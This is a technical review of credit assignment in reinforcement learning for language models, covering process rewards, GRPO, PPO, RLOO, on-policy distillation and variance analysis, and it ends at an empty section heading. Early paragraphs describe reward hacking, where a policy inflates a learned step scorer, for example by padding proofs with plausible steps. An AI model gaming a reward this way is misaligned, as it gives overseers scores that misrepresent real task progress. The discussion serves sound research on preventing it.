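In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping the process reward models it had tried during development. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned step scorer leads to reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to raise its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the scorer to counter this takes more computing and complicates the pipeline.

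DeepSeek considered process reward models useful for reranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It based this on its own experience and gave no figures that would let others check it. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier found an advantage for step rewards.

Steps are harder to define in mathematical reasoning than in agent tasks. Mathematical reasoning has no obvious boundaries, since a model can spread one idea over three paragraphs or put two in a single line. An agent's work is already divided into turns, each ending in a tool call or a message.

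Judging a turn is still hard, because an agent that opens the wrong file may have wasted the turn or may have ruled out a possible cause of the bug. Zhang examined 42 methods for explicit credit assignment in full and found that 32 explicitly address weak or missing checks on intermediate work. He also warns that step scorers and judge models only predict a step's value unless someone calibrates them against what happens when the task continues.

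Learned rewards for whole responses can also be hacked, which weakens reward hacking as an argument for whole-response scores. Z.ai describes outcome reward models as efficient and low in noise but prone to hacking. It considers judge models that write out an evaluation more robust but noisier, and uses both in GLM-5 alongside fixed rules. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards, both for whole responses and for parts of them, when it trained R1-Zero, an earlier model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reward was hard to exploit mainly because a program checked the answer.

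Step rewards create extra opportunities for hacking if developers simply add them up. If a scorer gives 0.2 to every plausible step, a five-step proof earns 1 and the same proof padded to ten steps earns 2. Developers can avoid this by rewarding only the change in the estimated chance of success. A step that repeats the previous one then earns nothing. If a misleading step raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.9 and the answer turns out to be wrong, the model gains 0.5 and later loses 0.9. The total over the response is always the final score minus the estimate at the start, so padding and misleading steps cannot increase it. Errors in the estimate can still make individual tokens more or less likely when they shouldn't be, as they do in PPO at a low λ. DeepSeek's objection is therefore strong against some step-reward designs but does not rule out all of them.

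### The cost of a value network

PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO removes this network, and *DeepSeekMath* gives the savings in memory and compute as one reason, adding that a value network is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

Group methods avoid that network and its memory use by sampling more responses to each prompt. For GLM-5's reasoning stage, Z.ai used groups of 32 and a batch size of 32. The final distillation stage no longer required comparing responses to the same prompt, so Z.ai reduced the group size to 1 and raised the batch size to 1,024. If the earlier batch size counts prompts, both stages used 1,024 responses per update, but the reasoning stage drew them from only 32 prompts. For a fixed number of responses, larger groups therefore reduce the variety of prompts in each update.

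Large developers also use extra models when they see a benefit. DeepSeek used more than ten teacher models in V4's final stage and built infrastructure specifically to get complete probability distributions from them. Z.ai returned to using a value network. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, tasks for the later model GLM-5.2 ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which it could not easily average within a group. The team switched from GRPO to PPO, whose value network can judge each attempt without a group to compare it with. GRPO is the simpler algorithm, but it had become less convenient for these tasks. Credit assignment under PPO is still implicit.

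### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher reads it. At each position, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose the student's token. The student then becomes more likely to write tokens that the teacher favours more than it does. In the version used for GLM-5, this comparison takes the place of the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

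If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the advantage is −2.30. Tokens in the same response can get very different advantages even if nobody scores it.

Xiaomi's *MOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling from several teachers, gives two advantages of the method. It provides a dense training signal, and it removes exposure bias, the mismatch that arises when a student trains on others' text but later has to continue its own. The signal is also available for problems too hard for the student. If all the student's attempts fail, GRPO provides no training signal, while the teacher can still show where it would have written something different.

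The teacher's comparison does not measure what a token contributed to success. A teacher that is more likely to write "hence" will penalise "so", even in a correct proof. It can also favour a token in a response that fails. The comparison comes closer to true credit in one special case, when the teacher is optimal for a reward with a KL penalty and the student is still identical to the reference model. The log-ratio multiplied by β then equals the token's reward plus the change in optimal value, by the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO. This equality stops holding as the student moves away from the reference model, and many reasoning pipelines train their teachers without a KL penalty.

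The teachers used in distillation often get their own skills from implicit credit assignment. DeepSeek used GRPO to train V4's specialists in domains such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one student. The GRPO training used one score per response and left token-level credit assignment to the optimiser, and the student learned the resulting skills through distillation.

Builders mainly adopted the method to combine skills. DeepSeek writes that merging the weights of different models, or training one model on all tasks together, often reduces performance. Z.ai found that later stages of reinforcement learning could erode skills learned in earlier ones, so it used the final checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers to recover them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among models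 that use specialised teachers. Lambert adds Kimi K3, with nine experts, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten, but notes that laboratories are far from unanimous.

Pipelines also differ in whether they keep the outcome reward during distillation. DeepSeek entirely replaced V4's mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation. *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists with the graders switched off, so success or failure on the task did not affect the student's updates. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi keeps the outcome reward by default, adding the outcome advantage, multiplied by a constant, to the teacher's log-ratio.

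*SMOPD* (2026) also keeps a score for the whole response, to prevent the student from imitating its teachers without regard to the task. *KDRL* (2025) provides some evidence for combining the two signals. Its combination of distillation and reinforcement learning beat GRPO by 2.6% and distillation alone by 1.1%. The comparison with GRPO also reflects what the teacher already knew, so it cannot isolate the benefit of a finer signal.

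Even with a teacher, the student's updates can be noisy if they depend only on the token it sampled. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the student samples the first token, the update raises that token's logit in proportion to 0.29. If it samples the second, the update raises the first token's logit in proportion to 0.80. Comparing the full distributions gives the average of these two updates, 0.55, every time.

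DeepSeek chose the teacher's complete distributions for V4 because estimates from sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that needs fewer resources, which keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. In *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), targets for several likely tokens also worked better overall than feedback on the sampled token, though the document-reading model had only 0.8 billion parameters. The developers of Motif 3 used only the sampled token's probability, even though their software supported complete distributions.

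### Adoption as evidence

Builders report continued gains as they scale up training. Xiaomi trained its coding agent in about 120,000 environments and reported rising success rates on two collections of real software problems, along with gains in mathematics and general reasoning. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and tool use together and saw stable improvements in all four. Together with R1 and V4's specialists, these models are good evidence that whole-response scores are enough to train strong models without explicit token-level credit, even when responses are very long.

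The published pipelines are much weaker evidence that implicit credit is efficient. A developer can get a strong model from a wasteful algorithm by using a better pretrained model, more prompts or more compute, and the developers of these pipelines changed all of these along with the algorithm. Developers also tend to report the system they finished and rarely the alternatives they abandoned. DeepSeek's remarks on process rewards are unusual because they discuss an abandoned alternative, though they give no figures.

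Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, includes 56 methods whose main contribution is a new way to assign credit. The best-known pipelines use none of them. This may be because the methods fail at scale, because the gains do not justify the engineering, or because large developers have not tried most of them.

Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash directly compares outcome rewards alone, distillation alone and the two together, with a separate curve for each. However, the distilled student learns from specialist models already trained with reinforcement learning, so a fair account of efficiency would have to include the computing used to train them. A fair test of explicit credit assignment would likewise have to include the computing used for step scorers and extra continuations.

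## Mathematical results on correctness, noise and sample cost

A short proof shows that an algorithm that gives every token of a response the same advantage still moves the model in the right direction on average. The number of responses needed for a reliable average is harder to establish. Theorists have reached both optimistic and pessimistic answers, largely because they make different assumptions about the data.

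### Why uniform credit is correct on average

Let $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ be the gradient of a chosen token's log-probability, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more likely. With one final score $R$ and a baseline $b$, uniform credit multiplies every $g_t$ by $R-b$. The claim is that, on average, this gives the same result as the true token advantages:

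$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,g_t\big].$$

The proof depends on the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Making one token more likely makes the others less likely, so the gradients cancel when averaged over everything the model might write next:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t] = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = 0.$$

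Any quantity that does not depend on the choice of token $t$ or on what follows it therefore contributes nothing on average when it multiplies $g_t$. Now split the score into three parts:

$$R - b = \underbrace{V(s_t) - b}_{\text{settled before token } t} + \;A_t\; + \underbrace{R - V(s_{t+1})}_{\text{luck after token } t}.$$

The part settled before token $t$ drops out for the reason just given. By definition, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the average score from $s_{t+1}$ onwards, so the luck after token $t$ averages zero whichever token the model chose, and only $A_t g_t$ remains.

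*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly splits the credit a token receives in GRPO into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens, which it calls aliased credit. It notes that in long sequences the aliased credit can vary far more than the token's own contribution. If the contributions are true advantages, the aliased credit averages zero, so it adds noise to the update without biasing it.

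The same reasoning applies to tasks with intermediate rewards that exist but can't be measured. If these rewards add up to the response's score, those received before token $t$ are already fixed, so they drop out too. He, Xia and Zhou (2025) treat this case in their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, presented in *Response-level Rewards Are All You Need For Online Reinforcement Learning In Llms*.

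*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls GRPO's uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure" because a single rollout doesn't show which tokens mattered. But the paper's derivation includes the cancellation above, which leaves the expected gradient correct.

They also derive a bias in GRPO's advantage estimate that grows with the number of turns when an agent receives rewards at each turn. GRPO credits turn $h$ with the total reward minus the average for the prompt, and that total includes rewards from earlier turns. The error is the sum of those earlier rewards plus $V(s_h) - V(s_0)$. Because this error is fixed before the agent acts at turn $h$, it biases the advantage estimate but not the average gradient. It does add noise to the gradient, which an algorithm could reduce by counting only rewards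 from turn $h$ onward and using a value network.

### Conditions for the proof

The responses must come from the current policy. Suppose the policy has changed since it wrote a 1,000-token response and now gives each token a 1% higher probability. An exact correction would multiply that response's gradient by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. PPO and GRPO instead use each token's own probability ratio and clip it, which prevents very large weights but makes the average gradient only approximately correct. Making only one update per batch avoids the problem.

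The baseline must not depend on the token being evaluated. RLOO meets this condition because it leaves the response's own score out of the average. GRPO includes that score, which shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ but does not change its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. For pass-or-fail scores and large groups, a prompt with success rate $p$ contributes $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO with this division therefore maximises the average of that function over prompts rather than the average success rate. Raising the success rate on any single prompt still increases this average.

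Dividing each response's loss by its own length $T$ also changes the objective. The update becomes the exact policy gradient for a different score, $(R-b)/T$. Suppose an opening phrase has no effect on the success rate, which is 50%, but tends to make correct answers 100 tokens long and wrong ones 1,000. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct answer scores 0.005 and a wrong one −0.0005, so the phrase averages 0.00225. A phrase with the opposite effect on length averages −0.00225, so training favours the first phrase even with unlimited samples. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states more generally that dividing by each response's own length can invalidate the cancellation between tokens, while dividing by the average length over all responses changes only the scale.

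### One decisive token among a thousand fillers

A small example shows how much noise the averaging has to remove. Suppose a response contains one decisive token with two equally likely options. One option leads to success 80% of the time and the other 20%. The response also contains 1,000 filler tokens, each a choice between two equally likely words that do not affect success. Every token has its own logit, success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the baseline is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other, so each response moves each logit up or down by 0.25.

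The decisive logit rises by 0.25 when the model picks the better option and succeeds, or picks the worse one and fails. This happens 80% of the time. Otherwise the logit falls by 0.25, so its average update is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. A filler logit rises and falls by 0.25 equally often, so its average update is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

After 100 responses, each filler's average update has a typical error of 0.025. The 1,000 fillers' errors are in independent directions, so their combined length is $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.025 = 0.79$, about five times the signal of 0.15. Reducing the combined error to 0.15 takes about 2,800 responses. With exact advantages, one response would be enough, because the decisive token would get 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from every response and the fillers would get nothing.

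The fillers do not slow down the decisive token here, because each token has its own logit. After 100 responses the decisive update is 0.15 ± 0.02, however many fillers there are. Over 100 small updates of 100 responses each, the decisive logit moves about 60 times as far as a typical filler logit drifts. The noise would slow learning if the software capped the norm of each update, as many trainers do. The decisive token would then account for about a fifth of the permitted norm, compared with all of it under exact credit.

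Real filler tokens are also less noisy than coin flips. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) calculates that the average push on a chosen token's logit is proportional to $1 - \sum_v \pi_v^2$, which is close to zero where the model is nearly certain of the next token. If the model chose one of the two words at each filler position with probability 0.99, the filler noise would match the signal after about 110 responses instead of 2,800. The noise therefore depends more on how many tokens the model is uncertain about than on the length of the response.

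Language models share parameters across positions instead of having a separate logit for each, which changes the example considerably. In the extreme case, one logit controls all 1,001 choices. Its average update is still 0.15, but it receives the noise from every filler, so improving the decisive token reliably takes thousands of responses. Sharing can also help when a useful habit, such as checking a calculation, has a small effect in many places. With 100 such places, the shared parameter gets 100 times the signal of one place and only about 10 times the noise.

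Sharing parameters across tokens does not affect the proof of correctness, but even with perfect credit assignment, an update would still change the probabilities of tokens that received no credit. For example, an update that makes "hence" more likely after one equation also makes it more likely after similar equations.

### How noise grows with length

In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) retracts an earlier statement that treating each token as an action makes training noisier than treating the whole response as one action. The two approaches give the same update when the only reward comes at the end. When rewards arrive during the response, the token-by-token approach is less noisy because it can leave out rewards that came before each token.

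Jang also explains where the idea of noise growing with the square of length came from. The variance of a sum of $T$ terms contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so it could grow as $T^2$ if the terms all pushed in the same direction. For a score between 0 and 1 and fresh samples, it cannot. The gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, because a later token's gradient averages zero whatever came before it. Hence

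$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R^2\,\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2 ,$$

and the right-hand side grows only in proportion to $T$ if the tokens' gradients have similar sizes. This holds with shared parameters too. The variance grows at most linearly with length, and the standard deviation grows with its square root.

Zhang also gives a variance proportional to $T$, but concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse in a pass-or-fail task with 100 turns than in a single-turn task. We can test this conclusion with the coin-flip example by treating each turn as one choice with its own logit and comparing a 100-turn task with a task that consists only of the decisive choice.

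| 100-turn task | Signal-to-noise ratio | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive turn, looking only at its own logit | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| One decisive turn, looking at the whole update | About 12 times worse | About 160 times as many |
| Every turn has a hundredth of the decisive turn's effect | About 125 times worse | About 16,000 times as many |

A variance 100 times larger makes the noise 10 times larger, so Zhang's formula does not support the figure of 100 for the ratio itself. That figure is a reasonable rough estimate of how many more responses the whole update needs. The ratio per action becomes 100 times worse only if each turn also matters about 100 times less.

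Some dilution of this kind is unavoidable. The turns' average squared advantages cannot add up to more than the variance of the score, which is at most 1/4 when the score is pass or fail. If 100 turns matter equally, their typical advantage is at most 0.05, whereas if only one turn matters, its typical advantage could be 0.5. Long tasks are hardest for uniform credit when success depends a little on every turn, and much easier when it depends on a few.

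GRPO also needs more samples when the model rarely succeeds. Mishra and colleagues show that the size of its gradient scales with the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, and the other groups produce no gradient. More precise credit would not help with those groups, because every response in them gets the same task reward.

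### Cancellation between winning and losing responses

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each token's log-probability before and after GRPO training steps. For nearly half the tokens, it moved in the opposite direction to the token's advantage. The proportion of tokens that became more likely was very similar in winning and losing responses. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on winning responses.

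Shared parameters account for this. To a first approximation, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The first term is the token's own credit. The sum collects the effects of all the other tokens, and each effect depends on how closely the two gradients align. Using only the model's last layer, Cheng and colleagues show that the effect is large mainly between two uses of the same word in similar contexts. For such a pair it is proportional to $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$, which is 0.25 if both words had probability 0.5 and 0.0001 if both had 0.99.

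They tested this by removing selected tokens from the loss. Compared with the normal update, removing random tokens was as likely to raise a given token's probability as to lower it. Removing other uses of the same word that the model had written with low confidence lowered the probability in about 75% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues propose that this coupling assigns credit. A word that appears equally often in winning and losing responses gets opposite pushes that cancel, while a word more specific to the winning responses keeps a positive push. For example, if four responses with advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1 all contain the same comma, and the pushes on it are equal in size, they add up to zero. If the comma had probability 0.99, training on the two winning responses alone would push it up slightly. Over many groups, rare responses without the comma would offset this with much larger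 downward pushes. But 92% of groups of eight would contain no such response, so the losing responses provide a correction that would otherwise come only occasionally.

This filter is more selective than counting words in successful and failed responses. Suppose the model writes "therefore" 90% of the time after a sound first step and 10% of the time after a faulty one, and the word has no effect on the result. It will be much more common in successful responses. But after a sound step, its logit gets a gradient of 0.1 when the model writes it and −0.9 when it doesn't, which average to zero. Since the chance of success is the same either way, the word gets no credit on average despite its strong correlation with success.

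The measurements fit the hypothesis. Training on winners alone mainly strengthened formatting and template words, while GRPO shifted emphasis to nouns, verbs and conjunctions used in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also estimated token values by sampling continuations. In both winning and losing responses, tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher values on average than those it made less likely. This is direct evidence of useful token credit, but because the difference is in averages, many individual tokens could still be credited wrongly.

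Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same update and balancing winning responses against losing ones within batches improved training at several model sizes. This result supports the hypothesis less directly, because balanced batches may also help by making the updates steadier.

In *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm must keep the updates to a token exchangeable between the responses in a group, so that updates to frequent tokens with little credit can cancel rather than cause drift unrelated to the reward. Dividing by response length breaks this condition, because a comma then counts for more in a short response than in a long one. They report that restoring the cancellation, at least approximately, made training more stable and sample-efficient. The paper's second version presents the idea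 differently, treating the differences between sampled responses as approximate tests of alternative decisions.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that larger groups of responses bring diminishing returns because the responses within a group are similar. While training Nemotron-4B on grade-school mathematics, they compared the gradients of the responses to each prompt in groups of two, four and eight. The effective rank, which measures how many distinct directions the gradients cover, stayed near 2 at every group size, although eight responses could have covered seven directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups. They varied only the group size, so the experiment cannot show that uniform credit caused the low rank.

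### The process reward implicit in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under assumptions they call mild, GRPO with one score per response is equivalent to an algorithm that uses process rewards. The process reward for a stretch of text is the average score of the responses in the group that share that stretch and all the text before it. This is the Monte Carlo method of estimating a step's value from several continuations, except that the continuations come from responses GRPO has already sampled.

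Suppose four of eight responses to a problem begin "Let n be even" and score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the other four begin "Try small cases" and score 0, 0, 1 and 0. The group average is 0.5. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages on the first opening add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. An algorithm that gave this opening a process reward of 0.75, its average score, and subtracted the group average would get 0.25 for each of the four responses, which also adds up to 1. The two methods give the opening the same total gradient because identical tokens after identical text have identical gradients, so their advantages can be added together.

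The process reward adds information only where responses share an opening. Once they diverge, it equals each response's final score, and shared openings tend to be short. If two responses chose the same token 90% of the time at each position, 12% of pairs would still be identical after 20 tokens and about 0.5% after 50. In a 20,000-token solution, nearly all the text would therefore be credited only with the final score. The theorem correctly describes what GRPO does at the openings, but it gives little reason to think GRPO can locate a mistake in the middle of a proof.

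Sullivan and Koller report that training with their correction for common openings improved results on reasoning tasks and reached peak performance sooner. The true gradient weights each opening in proportion to how often the policy writes it, so the correction makes the update biased. Their result suggests that a model can learn faster from biased updates than from unbiased ones.

### When outcome scores need only polynomially more data

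The results so far concern particular algorithms. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much information the data contain, regardless of the algorithm. In their setting, each step of an $H$-step episode has a true reward, and these rewards sum to a total between 0 and 1. The learner sees every step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

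Their method starts from a fixed set of $n$ episodes. On half of them, it fits a model of step rewards whose predictions add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It then uses this model to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and passes the result to any learning algorithm designed for step rewards. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the fitted model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

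$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward models under consideration, one of which must be correct. For a fixed error, the required number of episodes grows as $H^3$, which is steep but much slower than exponential growth. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number of episodes by eight if nothing else changes.

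The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often the policy that produced the data does. Before this result, the obvious analysis used the same ratio for whole episodes, which can be far larger. Suppose a task has 20 independent choices between two options, the data come from coin flips, and the target policy always picks the first option. If the state is only the position in the sequence, the target policy takes each action at most twice as often as the data policy, so $C = 2$. But it produces the episode made up entirely of first options $2^{20}$ times as often, or about a million. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough. They extend the result to preference data, including the analysis of DPO. The basic version guarantees a good final policy only if the data cover every policy the learner might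 end up with.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms and not from missing information. This conclusion needs qualification for language models, because the state in the token-level description is the whole text so far. Reaching the final state means having written the entire response, so the coverage of states and actions is the same as the coverage of whole responses, and the improvement disappears. If a policy gives each token of a particular 1,000-token response 10% more probability than the data policy did, $C$ is at least $10^{41}$. The theorem becomes useful again only if many different texts can count as the same state, for example all partial proofs that have established the same facts.

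They also show that the advantage function of any policy makes a good step reward when the learner can sample continuations or call a verifier, while $Q$, the expected final score after an action, can lead to a worse policy. Suppose approach A leads to a choice between certain success and certain failure, which the current policy makes at random, and approach B succeeds 80% of the time whatever the policy does next. The $Q$ values along the best path are 0.5 and 1 for A, a total of 1.5, and 0.8 and 0.8 for B, a total of 1.6, so a learner that adds up $Q$ values picks B. The advantage of an action is its $Q$ value minus the policy's average score from that point. If the current policy picks A and B equally often, its average score at the start is 0.65, and the advantages are −0.15 and 0.5 for A, a total of 0.35, and 0.15 and 0 for B, a total of 0.15. A learner that adds up advantages therefore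 picks A, which is correct because A can succeed every time.

### Lower bounds for long chains

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much less favourable result for chains of many stages, from semiconductor production to mathematical reasoning. In its model, each stage partly erases the difference between a good and a bad earlier stage. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each stage, a fraction $\eta^{H-t}$ of the signal from stage $t$ of $H$ remains when the outcome arrives, and the number of samples needed to detect it grows exponentially with the stage's distance from the outcome. With $\eta = 0.85$, an initial signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 samples, Emadi finds that the outcome is informative about roughly the last 47 stages. Doubling the number of samples extends this range by only about four stages.

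In his analysis, sampling more responses to the same prompt helps only up to a point, because correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes caps the effective number of independent samples at $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of responses counts as at most 10 independent ones. This cap applies to conclusions about prompts in general, but not to an estimate of one prompt's success rate, because responses drawn independently to a fixed prompt are uncorrelated given that prompt.

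The bound applies to detecting that an early step was good, which differs somewhat from improving the score. Near a success rate of 50%, a stage at the edge of the 47-stage range changes the chance of success by about half a percentage point, which is also the standard error of a success rate estimated from 10,000 samples. A step beyond this range is undetectable because it hardly affects the current policy's results, so failing to credit it does little harm at first. It can do more harm later if many such steps matter together or the model stops repairing an early mistake.

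*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proves that past a certain reasoning depth, the architecture restricts accuracy and no amount of training removes the restriction. Guo estimates this depth at 19 to 31 across twelve transformer architectures. Fine-tuning on ideal solutions, which supply a target for every token, recovered less than four percentage points. Because the limit is on what a model can compute, it would apply equally with perfect credit assignment and is not an argument against scoring whole responses.

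Emadi's and Jia and colleagues' results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Emadi points out that the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon in his setting, so Jia and colleagues' bound does too. He adds that independent concurrent work has also found an exponential gap between outcome and step rewards, but derived it from the complexity of the functions the learner must fit.

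The two sides also mean different things by process supervision, and the earlier example with 20 choices shows the difference. If the score is the fraction of correct choices, a learner with uniform credit needs only about 20 responses before the signal on each choice is as large as its noise. If the score is 1 when all 20 choices are correct and 0 otherwise, choosing by coin flip scores 1 about once in a million attempts. The step rewards of Jia and colleagues would not help in this second case, because the true reward is zero until the last choice. Emadi's step labels mark each choice as valid or invalid, so a single labelled response would reveal the correct option at every position. Someone has to supply these labels, because they contain information that the outcome reward lacks.

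Pretraining can make the all-or-nothing version feasible without such labels. A model that already makes each of the 20 choices correctly 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts, which is enough for a group of responses to contain both successes and failures. With 200 choices at the same accuracy, it would succeed less than once in a billion attempts.

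## Training experiments on human preference data

Uniform credit is right on average, but a developer also needs to know whether a few hundred thousand replies are enough to train a model with it. Experiments on preference data partly answer this. Some simplify credit assignment to see whether training gets worse, while others add token or segment rewards to see whether it gets better.

### PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO in *Back to Basics*

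*Back to Basics* is the best-known case for doing without a value network in RLHF. It trains Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, which have 112,000 comparisons. Fine-tuning and reward-model training used texts of at most 512 tokens, and every optimiser used the same reward model for a given dataset and base model.

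*Back to Basics* first varied λ, the GAE setting that determines how much PPO relies on its value network. With Llama-7B on HH, the reward rose with each increase in λ, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The paper concludes that noise is a minor problem in RLHF because a pretrained model has already ruled out most tokens. After the first token of a reply, the Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to its most likely next token and over 90% to the top 16. Near-certain choices add little noise, as the example with filler tokens showed.

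Low noise explains why λ = 1 was good enough, but not why λ = 0 was worse. With an accurate value network, λ = 0 would give every token its true advantage and should work at least as well as λ = 1. The worse result therefore suggests that the network's predictions were poor. A low λ may also have made them poorer, because with GAE-style targets the network is then trained at most positions on its own predictions instead of the score.

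In the main comparison, GPT-4 judged replies to 1,000 test prompts against the reference summaries in TL;DR and the human-preferred replies in HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
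| RLOO, two replies per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four replies per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

*Back to Basics* reports that RLOO with four replies beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. It concludes that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF and that modelling partial responses is unnecessary.

### Whether partial responses need modelling

The intermediate methods in the table divide the gap between PPO and RLOO into three steps. Vanilla policy gradient sets λ to 1 in PPO and removes clipping and probability ratios, which adds 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. REINFORCE then replaces the learned prediction at each position with a running average of scores, which adds 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. RLOO uses a separate baseline for each prompt and four replies instead of one, which adds the remaining 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points.

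Only the change from vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE tests whether partial responses need modelling, and its effect is small. With 1,000 prompts per method, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points, so all three differences could be due to chance. The result supports the claim that a learned prediction at each position was unnecessary in these runs, but not the claim that removing it helped.

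The near-tie is also weak evidence about accurate token credit, because neither method supplies it. At λ = 1 the value network only provides a baseline. It could reduce noise by learning which prompts usually produce high scores. RLOO estimates this from its other replies to the same prompt. Since the value network did no better than a single running average, it probably hadn't learned this, unless a baseline for each prompt matters little. In that case, most of RLOO's lead over REINFORCE would come from its extra replies. At the same number of training steps, RLOO with four replies per prompt trained on four times as many replies as PPO.

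The largest gap, on HH with Llama, also involves a PPO run that seems to have gone wrong. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four replies. GPT-4 chose the more helpful reply, and a reply of a dozen words seldom wins such a comparison. Among the methods that generated replies during training, win rates follow reply length almost exactly. *Back to Basics* does not explain the short replies. One possible cause is that a value network that predicts poorly gives much of a positive score to the end token, which teaches the model to stop early.

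The tuning was limited, though not obviously unfair to PPO. The researchers tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO, vanilla policy gradient and RLOO, and also $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for RLOO. They used $10^{-6}$ for all three methods, so RLOO gained nothing from its extra trial. They tried no lower rate, and any of the methods might have done better with one.

A comparison with RAFT, which fine-tunes the model only on the best of several sampled replies, is more direct evidence of how implicit credit works. RLOO beat RAFT by 2.1, 9.9 and 3.8 points with two replies per prompt, and by 4.7, 1.6 and 0.8 with four. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that losing replies help to cancel undeserved credit. But RAFT also ignores how much better the best reply was, which could explain part of the gap. Adding random noise to the reward model's scores reduced RAFT's reward far more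 than RLOO's, because RAFT depends on correctly identifying the best reply.

These replies were all short. DPO, the most verbose method, averaged 104 tokens on HH with Llama, about a fifth of the 500 tokens that Zhang gives for a typical RLHF reply. The experiment therefore does not show whether a value network becomes useful for longer replies.

### Better results from PPO

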